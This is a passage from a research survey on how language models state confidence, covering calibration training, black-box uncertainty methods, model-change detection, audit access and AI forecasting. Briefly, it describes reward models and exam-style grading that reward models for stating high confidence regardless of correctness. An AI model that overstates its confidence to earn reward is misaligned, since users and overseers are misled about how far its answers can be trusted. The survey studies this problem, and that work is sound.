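Model size can explain only part of the difference between these conclusions. Gemma, with 27 billion parameters, may well evaluate its answers better than a model with 3 billion. But the DeepMind team also found the stored signal in Qwen 2.5 7B, and the studies by Miao and Ungar and by Zhao and colleagues tested versions of the same model. In the DeepMind tests, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.65 for Qwen and 0.71 for Gemma.

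The difference in prompts matters more, because Gemma rated an answer it had already given, while Miao and Ungar's models rated their chances of being correct before they answered. A signal that forms after an answer can't affect a rating made before it. A model whose advance ratings match its accuracy poorly could therefore still rate its finished answers more accurately.

The studies differ most in what they measured. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* identifies what determines the stated number. Miao and Ungar measured how closely that number follows accuracy, and Zhao and colleagues studied what inflates it on a selected set of wrong answers. A signal can form automatically, control the stated number and contain information that logprobs lack, yet still predict only moderately well whether the answer is right.

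Researchers disagree mainly about whether the stored signal measures the quality of the answer. The Gemma experiments don't show that it does, because the researchers built their steering vector only from correctly answered questions, so it separates high confidence from low but not right answers from wrong. Zhao and colleagues' substitutions suggest that a large part of the signal in small models is a bias toward the model's own answer. This fits Seo and colleagues' finding that confidence often barely changes with the answer.

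A direct test of self-evaluation would measure Gemma's stored signal for several answers to the same question. If the signal were higher for right answers than for equally familiar wrong ones, the case for self-evaluation would be much stronger. For now, the evidence supports the narrower claim that the stated number comes from a calculation the model has already carried out on its answer, and that this calculation is only moderately related to correctness.

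### Causes of overconfidence in training

In preference training, developers often use a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which replies people will prefer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2025), Leng, Huang and colleagues found that such reward models gave higher ratings to replies with high confidence scores, regardless of the quality of the answer. A model trained to maximize these ratings would be rewarded for writing "95%" whether or not its answer was likely to be right.

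*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that exam-style grading also encourages overconfidence. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of success is worth 0.1 points on average. Admitting uncertainty is worth nothing. If a wrong answer instead cost three points, the expected score for answering would be

$$p - 3(1 - p) = 4p - 3$$

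and a model would gain from answering only when its chance of being right, $p$, was above 75%.

This argument explains why models guess, but it doesn't fully explain why they state high confidence. Under the same grading, a model could guess and add "10% confident" without lowering its score. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports results consistent with this distinction. Training Qwen3-8B with a reward that depended only on correct answers, and not on stated confidence, raised its math accuracy from 59.3% to 64.2% but did little to change its existing overconfidence. Its ECE fell from 0.344 to 0.315 on math and rose from 0.469 to 0.515 on other subjects.

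### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can instead make the stated number part of the training objective. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, adapted the Brier score to the way a model writes numbers. If the model has a probability $q_i$ of writing a confidence of $i$%, and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the penalty is

$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

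If an answer is wrong and the model has a 70% chance of writing "90%" and a 30% chance of writing "40%", the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.615. If the model always wrote "40%", the penalty would be 0.16. Over many answers that each have a two-thirds chance of being right, the model gets the lowest average penalty by always writing "67%". The training data only needs to show whether each answer was right, and doesn't need to include a target confidence.

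Li and colleagues trained three open models on questions that require several steps of reasoning, then tested them on that set and four others. Average ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama, from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral and from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen. Qwen's error was still 0.421 on the kind of question used in training, so even a sound scoring rule doesn't guarantee good calibration.

RLCR, a method from Damani and colleagues (2026), uses reinforcement learning. The model writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence $c$, and receives the reward

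$$R = y - (c - y)^2$$

The model again earns the most reward on average by stating its true chance of a right answer, $p$. Its expected reward is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model still benefits from finding better answers. At $p = 0.6$, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 95% earns about 0.24.

The table shows Qwen3-8B's results with RLCR, from *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. All the training questions were mathematical. "Preparation" is an extra training stage that the paper introduces.

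| | Accuracy, math | AUROC, math | ECE, math | AUROC, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.3% | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| Preparation, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

RLCR improved both calibration and ranking on math, but much less on other subjects. On those subjects its Brier score was 0.311, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always stating 50% confidence.

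### Scores concentrated before training starts

One obstacle is that reinforcement learning can reward only what a model actually writes. Before this training, Qwen3-8B and two other open models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, and they were similarly confident when wrong. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of writing a particular confidence value, $u_i$ is its expected reward and $J$ is the average reward, the size of the push toward that value is

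$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

If "30%" would be the best score but the model writes it only once in 1,000 responses, the push toward it during training is only a thousandth of the difference in reward. The model may therefore keep choosing among a few high numbers. After RLCR, Qwen's accuracy was 39.1 points lower on a hard set of math problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

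The researchers also report that AUROC failed to rise during RLCR training. This is hard to reconcile with the increase from 0.719 to 0.824 in their main results, unless they measured the two on different questions.

Their preparatory stage gives the model examples of both low and high confidence. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and 100% if the response is right, or 0% if it is wrong. For a question with a 60% success rate, right responses get a target of 80% and wrong ones 30%. They then choose an equal number of examples for each target. The model learns to state confidence from all the examples but learns the reasoning only from the correct ones.

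*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) shows that training a model to state its confidence can fail when the training data contains few low scores. The study trained Gemma 3 4B on confidence targets based on how many of ten sampled answers were correct. A preregistered filter kept only questions whose most common answer was right. This removed most of the low targets, and the AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

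Without the filter, AUROC rose to 0.774. Cacioli had not planned this second attempt and describes it as exploratory. The model gave nearly every answer a confidence score of either 5% or 95%, but the answers scored 95% were right 77.1% of the time and those scored 5% were right 22.3%. Accuracy on trivia also fell, from 57.2% to 49.7%. In a control with shuffled targets, AUROC was 0.501, so the improvement depended on the targets and not just on learning a format.

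Before any training, a probe on Gemma's last layer had an AUROC of 0.805. Like Miao and Ungar's result, this suggests that a small model's activations can contain much more information about correctness than its stated confidence does. Even after the successful training, the stated confidence had a lower AUROC than the probe.

### What a trained score follows

A score that works well after training may still rely on different information for different questions. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Accuracy on a question meant the probability the model gave to the correct option. The models' stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with this accuracy before training, and the new scores had a correlation of 0.73 after training.

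The two figures come from different formats, since the untrained models wrote a number, while a linear readout attached to the last layer produced the trained score. The researchers also adjusted the model's weights to support this readout, which left the adjusted version unable to answer questions. The increase therefore doesn't show that the models learned to state their confidence better. Part of the increase may come from reading activations instead of text. Miao and Ungar's probe reached 0.80 without any change to the model, although on a different task.

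Yax and colleagues then compared the trained score with accuracy and with how concentrated the model's answers were. For $M$ options with entropy $H$, they define this consistency as

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M}$$

Suppose a model gives a wrong option a probability of 0.97 and the other three options 0.01 each. Its accuracy on the question is 0.01, but its consistency is about 0.88. If its confidence score tracks consistency rather than accuracy, the score will be high, and the user will have no warning that the answer is probably wrong.

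On arithmetic questions close to the training data, the trained score for Qwen3.5-9B had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions from specialties absent from training, it had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Many answers that the model consistently got wrong received high scores. The other models showed the same pattern, with the score tending to follow consistency more closely the further a question was from the training data.

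Yax and colleagues compare the accuracy signal to the knowledge of an outside observer who has seen the model's record, and the consistency signal to a report of the model's own state. On this account, training on graded answers can teach a model which familiar topics it handles badly, but not give it a general ability to detect its confident errors.

### What carries over to closed models

Closed models probably share some of these mechanisms, since preference training and exam-style grading are common. But the largest model in these studies of model internals had 27 billion parameters, and most had fewer than ten billion. Researchers could repeat the work on much larger open models. Only the companies that make GPT-6 Astra and Claude can find out whether a confidence signal forms after the answer in those models, or whether it points in the same direction as accuracy.

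Outsiders also can't tell how a company has trained its model to state confidence. The good calibration of some recent closed models could come from a method like RLCR, from better general ability or from a close match between the model's usual confidence score and the test's difficulty. These explanations imply different calibration on new questions. A model trained to state confidence on math questions might be well calibrated on another math test and much worse calibrated on legal questions.

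Researchers can test some of the internal studies' predictions on closed models. When they have a model rate several answers to one question, they can include a synonym and a plausible error, as Zhao and colleagues did. They can also look for questions on which the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. High scores on those questions would suggest that the model's confidence follows consistency more than accuracy. The scores wouldn't show which internal signal produced them, because a model that habitually writes "95%" would give the same result.

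## What researchers lose without access, and what can stand in for it

The table shows which questions outsiders can answer about a closed model at each level of access. The middle column applies when the interface returns a short list of likely tokens for each position in the reply, as OpenAI's chat interface does for some models.

| Question | Text only | Text and logprobs | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
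| Do the scores predict right answers? | Yes, with an answer key | Yes, with an answer key | Yes, with an answer key |
| How likely is the model to give this answer? | Estimate from repeated runs | Exact for a one-token answer without hidden reasoning, otherwise repeated runs | Exact for any wording without prior reasoning, otherwise repeated runs |
| How likely was an answer it didn't give? | Only if the answer turns up in other runs | Only if its token is on the list | Yes |
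| What inside the model produces the stated number? | No | No | Partly, with probes and steering |
| Has the model changed since last month? | Usually, at a small cost | Yes, for a few cents a year | Yes, by comparing files |
| Has it memorized the test questions? | Sometimes, if it can recite them | Little better than text only | Often, with a statistical test |

### Counting answers

If a model gives a certain answer with probability $p$, the share of $n$ independent runs that produce it has a standard error of

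$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For $p = 0.6$ and 20 runs, the standard error is about 0.11, so the estimate could easily fall anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 takes 2,400 runs. For a one-token answer, a single request with logprobs would give the probability directly. Lacking logprobs matters less for reasoning models, because even a user who has them must count answers over many chains of hidden reasoning.

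Rare outputs are much more expensive to study. An output with probability $p$ has a $1 - (1-p)^n$ chance of appearing at least once in $n$ runs. If it occurs once in 10,000 runs on average, a 95% chance of seeing it takes about 30,000 runs, and estimating its probability to within about 10% takes roughly a million. At one cent per run, that is $300 and $10,000 respectively. A single request could give the same probability as a logprob of −9.21, provided the token was among those whose logprobs the API returned.

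Counts of repeated outputs depend on the company's sampling settings as well as the network. If the software discards unlikely tokens before each draw, as Claude's top-p setting did in the 2023 tests by Tian and colleagues, a rare output may never appear, however many times the researcher runs the model.

### Grouping answers by meaning

To count answers, a researcher needs a rule for when two of them are the same. This is easy for the letters A to D and harder for sentences. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, proposed a measure that groups answers by meaning before computing how spread out they are. Their standard version weights the answers by their token probabilities. A second version, discrete semantic entropy, needs only text and works as follows:

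1. Ask the model the same question several times. They used ten samples at a temperature of 1.
2. Take the answers one by one and compare each with a member of every existing group. If each answer implies the other in the context of the question, they belong together. Otherwise the new answer starts its own group. A second language model makes these judgments.
3. Divide the size of each group by the number of answers to get its share $q$, and add up $-q \ln q$ over the groups to get the entropy.

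Suppose that of ten answers about the capital of Australia, six mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The entropy over these meanings is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. If the six Canberra answers came in three different wordings, two of each, the entropy over exact wordings would be 1.56, which would make the model look much less certain. With ten answers, the entropy over meanings ranges from 0, when all have the same meaning, to 2.30, when all have different meanings.

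The method requires ten runs plus the comparisons. If all ten answers agree, there are nine pairs to compare, each in both directions, for 18 judgments. If they all differ, there are 45 pairs and 90 judgments.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, for example, a model may name the right mutation in one run and a different one in the next. Across 30 combinations of open models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for predicting errors, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.698 for P(True). The discrete version, which does not use token probabilities, performed similarly in these tests.

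The researchers also applied the discrete version to GPT-4, which returned no logprobs at the time. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people, from which they extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The researchers used questions instead of regenerating whole paragraphs because a new paragraph might cover someone's family where the first covered their career, which would look like disagreement. The entropy of the answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

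The grouping step introduces errors. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one run and "1 October 1998" in two others, the program treated these as different meanings and reported uncertainty where there was little. Ten samples can also miss a meaning altogether, and they will miss one with a probability of 5% about 60% of the time. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) attributes this weakness to finite sampling in general.

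Semantic entropy is calculated for a question as a whole, so in the Canberra example it is 0.90 whichever answer the user received. The agreement score is calculated for each answer, and is 0.6 for Canberra and 0.1 for Melbourne. A company deciding whether to show a particular answer needs a score specific to that answer.

### When every sample is wrong

A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it in every run. Its semantic entropy is then 0 and its agreement score is 1, as for a fact it knows well. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not detect such errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured the effect on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions. With five samples per question, average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, which gave an AUROC of only 0.58. Linear probes on the same task reached 0.77 to 0.92. The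 probes had the advantage of training on graded answers, but the gap is large enough to suggest that some useful information is missing from the text alone here.

Semantic entropy does worse on harder questions. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested it on 700 difficult questions with Llama 3.1 8B, which got 21% of them right. The AUROC was slightly worse than chance, and increasing the number of samples from ten (0.476) to forty (0.477) did not help. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similar, at 0.489. The same program reached 0.740 on ordinary trivia, so a simple programming error is unlikely to explain the low scores.

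Hayes and colleagues give two reasons. On some tasks, the model repeats the same long, mistaken reasoning in every sample. Also, the small model that checks whether answers agree was trained on pairs of short sentences, so it works poorly on arguments several paragraphs long. A better checking model might fix the second problem but not the first.

Researchers can also vary the question between samples, which *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) treats as a separate family of methods. One such method had an AUROC of 0.482 on the 700 questions for Llama, and 0.588 and 0.553 on two larger open models. Chance is 0.5, so rewording the question did not reliably expose errors either.

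Logprobs would not have fixed these results, since the average logprob of Llama's answers had an AUROC of only 0.413 on the same 700 questions. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues found only a narrow gap between methods that use token probabilities and those that use text (0.605 against 0.522 in one comparison), and neither was much use. The lack of logprobs may therefore matter less than it seems for predicting errors on hard questions, but it matters more for experiments that need the probability of a chosen answer.

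### Borrowing another model's probabilities

When researchers need the probability of an answer that a closed model didn't write, they can use the probability from an open model, called a surrogate, instead. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) tested this on twelve sets of multiple-choice questions. The table shows AUROC for three closed models, with Llama 2 70B as the surrogate.

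| Answers from | Stated confidence | Llama 2's probability | Weighted mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.646 | 0.657 | 0.699 |
| Claude 1.3 | 0.637 | 0.671 | 0.687 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.514 | 0.708 | 0.709 |

The surrogate did at least as well as each model's own stated confidence, but it supplied Llama's confidence in its own answer. If GPT-4 chose B and Llama chose A with a probability of 0.9, GPT-4's answer still got a score of 0.9. The method therefore works only to the extent that the same questions are hard for both models. Llama 2 70B and GPT-4 tended to be right on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.39, while the smaller Llama 2 13B had a correlation of 0.19 and was a worse surrogate. On TruthfulQA, however, the 70B model's probabilities had an AUROC of about 0.54 for GPT-4's answers, well below the 0.665 for GPT-4's stated confidence.

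A surrogate can also score the closed model's own words. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) tested this on long tasks that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and an open model had carried out with software tools. It used the open model Qwen3.8-27B to compute the length-adjusted probability of each model's final action. This probability predicted success with an AUROC of 0.47, 0.61 and 0.46 on three sets of tasks.

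On the first set, these scores looked well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.10, because they clustered around 0.69, close to the success rate of 0.73. The invented Model A at the start of the report shows the same pattern. The procedure also requires the exact text that preceded each action, which users of closed agent software may not be able to reconstruct.

Neither study shows that a surrogate's probability resembles the closed model's own, because testing that would require the probability that the closed model withholds. The studies test only whether the surrogate's probability predicts success, and for that purpose it ranges from moderately useful to useless.

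### Predicting errors without a probe

No outside method can replace a probe for reading a closed model's activations, but a separate model can learn from graded examples to predict which answers are wrong. Hayes and colleagues trained an open model with 8 billion parameters as a calibrator called Pinocchio, using 32,419 graded responses from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Pinocchio takes a question and a response and returns a probability that the response is correct, without querying the model that produced it.

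On 1,953 new responses, Pinocchio had an AUROC of 0.863, compared with 0.610 for the answering models' stated confidence and 0.649 for stated confidence combined with response length. Pinocchio averaged 0.814 on thirteen models whose responses it had not been trained on, including GPT-6 Astra.

Pinocchio's performance depends on its training data. A version trained only on responses from the four strongest models averaged 0.649 on eleven unseen models, compared with 0.814 for the version also trained on responses from three weaker ones. Pinocchio's prompt normally names the test and the answering model. Without those names, its AUROC fell from 0.863 to 0.813, so part of its success comes from having learned which tests are hard. On Humanity's Last Exam it reached only 0.616, and more than half of the rare correct answers scored below 0.2.

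This may be the best substitute available for a company that wants to catch errors, and a version with 0.8 billion parameters works about as well. But it shows nothing about how a closed model produces its stated confidence.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that calibration has to come from outside a language model because its stated confidence is just more generated text. All three are affiliated with a company developing an alternative. However, developers can improve calibration from within the model through training methods such as RLCR. Only the company that owns a closed model can train it this way, so its customers have to correct the scores afterwards.

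The usual correction, Platt scaling, fits a curve to graded answers. It turns a score $s$ into

$$p' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as + b)}}$$

with $a$ and $b$ chosen to match the success rates. Another method, isotonic regression, fits a series of rising steps instead. Both change the level of the scores. Platt scaling leaves their order alone as long as $a$ is positive, while isotonic regression can merge neighboring scores.

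Neither can separate answers that start with the same score. If a model answers 1,000 questions and gives 900 of its answers a score of 95, those 900 will still share a score after either is applied.

| Stated score | Answers | Right | Wrong | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 900 | 720 | 180 | 80% |
| 60% | 100 | 30 | 70 | 30% |

The correction reduces the calibration error from 0.165 to 0, but AUROC stays at 0.62. The 900 answers in the top group include 180 of the 250 errors, and all 900 now have a score of 80%. A reviewer who has checked the other 100 answers can't use the scores to decide which of the 900 to check next.

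Hayes and colleagues found almost exactly this with real scores. Platt scaling cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.299 to 0.034 but left its AUROC at 0.610. The Brier score improved from 0.326 to 0.232, which is only slightly better than the 0.249 they would have got by giving every answer a confidence of 53%, about the share of answers that were right.

In tests by Shrivastava and colleagues, GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 for half of the questions, so a user needs a second signal to rank those answers. Adding Llama's probabilities with a weight of only 0.1%, which does little more than order the tied answers, raised AUROC from 0.646 to 0.692.

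### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, rather than correcting a score. With a closed model, the share of repeated runs that give an answer can serve as that answer's score. To reach 90% with 99 graded questions, a researcher records the right answer's share for each question, sorts the 99 shares and takes the tenth lowest as the cutoff. For a new question, the set includes every answer whose share is at least that high.

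This works because the new question is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The share for its right answer falls below the cutoff only if it is one of the ten lowest, which happens at most 10% of the time. In general, for a permitted error rate $\alpha$,

$$P(\text{right answer in the set}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Suppose the cutoff is 0.15. If 20 runs give Canberra 12 times, Sydney five times and Melbourne three times, all three go into the set. If they give Canberra 19 times and Sydney once, the set contains only Canberra. The user can see from the size of the set how far the model has narrowed down the possible answers.

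The guarantee holds even if the scores are poor, but then the sets become too large to be useful. If the model never produced the right answer to ten of the 99 graded questions, the cutoff is 0 and the set must include every possible answer. For a multiple-choice question that means all the options, but an open question has no such list. Hayes and colleagues tested the ranking of a conformal method that needs no logprobs and got AUROCs between 0.497 and 0.574 on hard questions, but they did not report its coverage.

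The 90% is also an average. If three quarters of the questions are easy and have 99% coverage, the remaining quarter can have 63% coverage and the total will still be 90%. A hospital that relied on the overall figure could badly overestimate the coverage for its rare cases.

### New questions and new versions

Recalibration and conformal prediction both assume that new questions resemble the graded ones and that the model stays the same. In the invented example, if only 65% of a new version's answers in the top group are right, the correction will still give 80%.

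New labels can fix part of the problem. When Hayes and colleagues trained versions of Pinocchio without certain subject areas and tested them on those areas, the ECE was 0.271. Refitting the scores on about 100 graded answers from the new area cut the ECE to 0.050 but did not restore the lost AUROC. On four open models absent from the training data, 100 labels reduced the average ECE from 0.259 to 0.076 with Platt scaling and 0.058 with isotonic regression. Most companies can afford 100 labels, but they have to know when to collect them.

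### Detecting a silent change

Logprobs make it very cheap to detect when a company changes a model without telling its users. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token and record the logprobs of the likeliest tokens. Even an unchanged model returns slightly different values each time, so they average several requests from each period and compute the mean difference over $m$ tokens:

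$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \bigl|\bar{a}_i - \bar{b}_i\bigr|$$

Here $\bar{a}_i$ and $\bar{b}_i$ are token $i$'s average logprobs in the two periods. They then shuffle the requests between the periods many times. If shuffling almost never produces a difference as large as the observed one, the model has probably changed.

The method distinguished 290 altered versions of five open models from the originals with an AUROC of 0.915. It could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Repeating 100 algebra questions every hour instead would cost $332 a year, and that approach had a lower AUROC of 0.878.

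The team also monitored 189 real endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular provider, for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models hosted by other companies, and none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a specific change. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned logprobs.

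In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) describe a later method that needs only text. They look for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are practically tied. At a temperature of 0, most prompts give the same token every time, but these prompts alternate unpredictably between the two. A tiny change in the model breaks the tie, and one of the tokens stops appearing. An unchanged model still gives the same token three times in a row a quarter of the time, so the researchers combine five such prompts.

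This reached an AUROC of 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year, about 16 times as much as the logprob method but far less than the $67 for the nearest text-only alternative. Tied prompts turned up on 78% of 131 endpoints. Eight of 53 endpoints changed during 23 days of monitoring. A public changelog corroborated one of these changes, showing that the provider Together AI had redirected a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model.

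The text-only method may fail on some of the models where it would be most useful. It failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token was not visible. OpenAI's models also don't accept a temperature setting while reasoning is on, so a user can't set GPT-6 Astra's temperature to 0. The study covered only cheap endpoints, so it is unknown whether the method works on the most expensive models.

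Someone has to grade new answers to find out whether the confidence scores have become worse, because an alarm alone can't show this. If accuracy is 80%, an estimate from 100 graded answers has a standard error of four percentage points, which is small enough to detect a fall to 65% but not one to 76%.

### Memorized test questions

A model that has seen a test during training may be both right and confident for reasons that won't carry over to new questions. Researchers can test for this statistically if they can get the probability the model assigns to any chosen text. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, compare a test's questions in their published order with the same questions shuffled. If the model has never seen the test, the published order should be no more probable than any other, so the chance that it is more probable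 than all of 99 random orders is 1 in 100. The method worked on models with as few as 1.4 billion parameters and on tests of 1,000 questions.

Despite the title, the method needs logprobs for text the researcher supplies, and chat interfaces return them only for text the model writes. Researchers can instead give the model the beginning of a test item and see whether it can complete it. *Time Travel in LLMs* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) compares completions from prompts that name the dataset with completions from prompts that don't. The best version of this method agreed with human experts in 92% to 100% of cases on whether a model had seen a dataset.

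A nearly word-for-word completion is strong evidence of memorization. Failure to produce one is much weaker evidence against it, because a model can have learned an answer without being able to reproduce the question, and because companies train their models not to reproduce some texts.

### The debate over access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than the ability to send prompts. With access to weights and activations, auditors can search for failures more efficiently, examine how a model produces its output and retrain it to uncover hidden abilities. They also call for access to documents about how the company built and tested the model. For confidence scores, access to weights and activations would let outsiders repeat the probing and steering experiments on the models people actually use.

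Companies have real reasons to refuse access. Logprobs exposed part of OpenAI's models in 2024. They can also help an attacker reconstruct the prompt behind a reply, as Chauvin and colleagues note, and many products depend on hidden prompts. Competitors could also use logprobs to train imitations. Stolen weights would be worse, since the thief could run the model without restrictions.

These objections are stronger against public access than against access for auditors. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their tests through a restricted interface or on the company's premises, under legal agreements, without taking a copy of the weights. A company could also return logprobs to the public with fewer risks than in 2024. The attack described earlier combined logprobs with a user-controlled bias on each token, and it would be much harder without that bias. Exposure of hidden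 prompts and imitation of the model would remain concerns.

European rules provide some access for auditors. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) adds detail for the most capable models. Under its safety chapter, signatories should give evaluation teams adequate access, including to activations, gradients and logits where appropriate, and should use independent outside evaluators, with exceptions. These provisions concern the assessment of severe risks and don't entitle ordinary customers or academic researchers to logprobs.

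## Evidence from forecasting, medicine, agents and human users

Users without access to a model's internals can still check whether its confidence scores lead to better decisions. Most users care more about this than about benchmark results. However, the findings are harder to interpret, because a score in real use is often one part of a system that searches for news, averages many runs and corrects the result.

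### Forecasting

In forecasting, the stated probability is itself the answer. A live tournament also rules out memorized answers, because nobody knows the outcomes yet.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems, called bots, and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions. It compares the two teams by the probability each gave to the outcome that occurred:

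$$\text{score} = 100 \ln \frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{professionals}}}$$

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots averaged −0.26 points per question in summer 2026. If the professionals gave an outcome 60%, that score means the bots gave it 59.8%. In the second quarter of 2025, the average was −20.03, which would mean the bots gave the same outcome 49%.

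The summer difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), but this doesn't prove that the teams were equally good. Professionals took the top four places in the summer ranking of individuals. In spring 2026, the bots averaged −1.25 over 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37.

Part of the bot team's score comes from selection and averaging. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* explains that the organizers chose the ten bots by their results on separate questions and used the median of their forecasts for yes-or-no questions. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots lowered the team's score, and in the summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

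Metaculus also enters its own simple bots, which use much the same prompt with different models. Each bot collects news about the question and asks the model to consider how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, and how each outcome could come about. The model then writes a probability as a percentage. The bot usually repeats this five times and combines the results into a forecast. The best of these bots came 18th out of 173 in the spring.

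The investment firm Bridgewater built a more elaborate system, which Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe in *AIA Forecaster*. Ten agents search for news independently, and each states a probability. A supervisor agent looks for disagreements among them, runs more searches and replaces the average if it has high confidence in its revision. The last step moves the forecast $p$ away from 50%:

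$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \sqrt{3}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%. The table shows Brier scores on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Median of a public survey | 0.1451 |
| Average of ten runs, no search | 0.1230 |
| One run with search | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs with search | 0.1140 |
| With the supervisor | 0.1125 |
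| Median of superforecasters | 0.1110 |
| Full system | 0.1076 |

Superforecasters are people with an exceptional forecasting record. A single probability stated by a model that had searched the news was much more accurate than the public's forecasts. The later steps reduced the Brier score by a further 9%, which moved the system from slightly behind the superforecasters to slightly ahead, though the final difference was not statistically significant. That single probability therefore accounted for most of the system's accuracy, but the claim that it matches the best human forecasters depends on the later steps.

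It is unclear how much the supervisor contributed. Applying the last step to the plain average of the ten forecasts gave 0.1076, the same result as the full system.

These questions had already been resolved, so a search could have returned the outcome. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results leaked later information, and found that the leaks hardly changed the score. They also tested the system on live prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. On the 64 markets that closed during the test, its Brier score was 0.1002 with search and 0.3609 without. Without search, the system did worse than a forecaster who always states 50%, who would score 0.25.

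Moving models' forecasts further from 50% improves them, even though models often overstate their confidence in their answers. Alur and colleagues suggest that this is because post-training makes models hedge toward 50%. Averaging forecasts probably contributes too. If five agents find a decisive article and state 95%, and five miss it and state 60%, the average is 77.5%, although the article justifies 95%.

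The human results support this second explanation. The superforecasters' median forecasts also improved when made more extreme. The best multiplier was 1.72 for the superforecasters, almost exactly $\sqrt{3}$, and 2.27 for the AI system.

Some systems receive a good forecast with the question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system that runs Gemini 3.1 Pro five times, averages the results and recalibrates them. For questions taken from prediction markets, the system receives the market price, which is already a probability. For questions from one database of economic statistics, it doesn't use the language model.

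The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced in July 2026 that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). But *The Copier Line* calculates that 442 of the benchmark's 527 forecasters would have scored better by copying the market price they had been shown.

Alur and colleagues found the same problem on 76 market questions. Their model had a Brier score of 0.103 when it had the market price but no search, which was worse than the price alone at 0.096. With both the price and search, it scored 0.075. On 1,610 harder questions from heavily traded markets, the full system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111. A weighted combination of the two scored 0.106, so the system's forecasts contained some information that the price lacked.

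*AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's analyses, reports that 86% of the winning bot builders in fall 2025 combined several forecasts. The winners made about 28 model calls per question, compared with seven for other participants. Recalibration improved the bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions.

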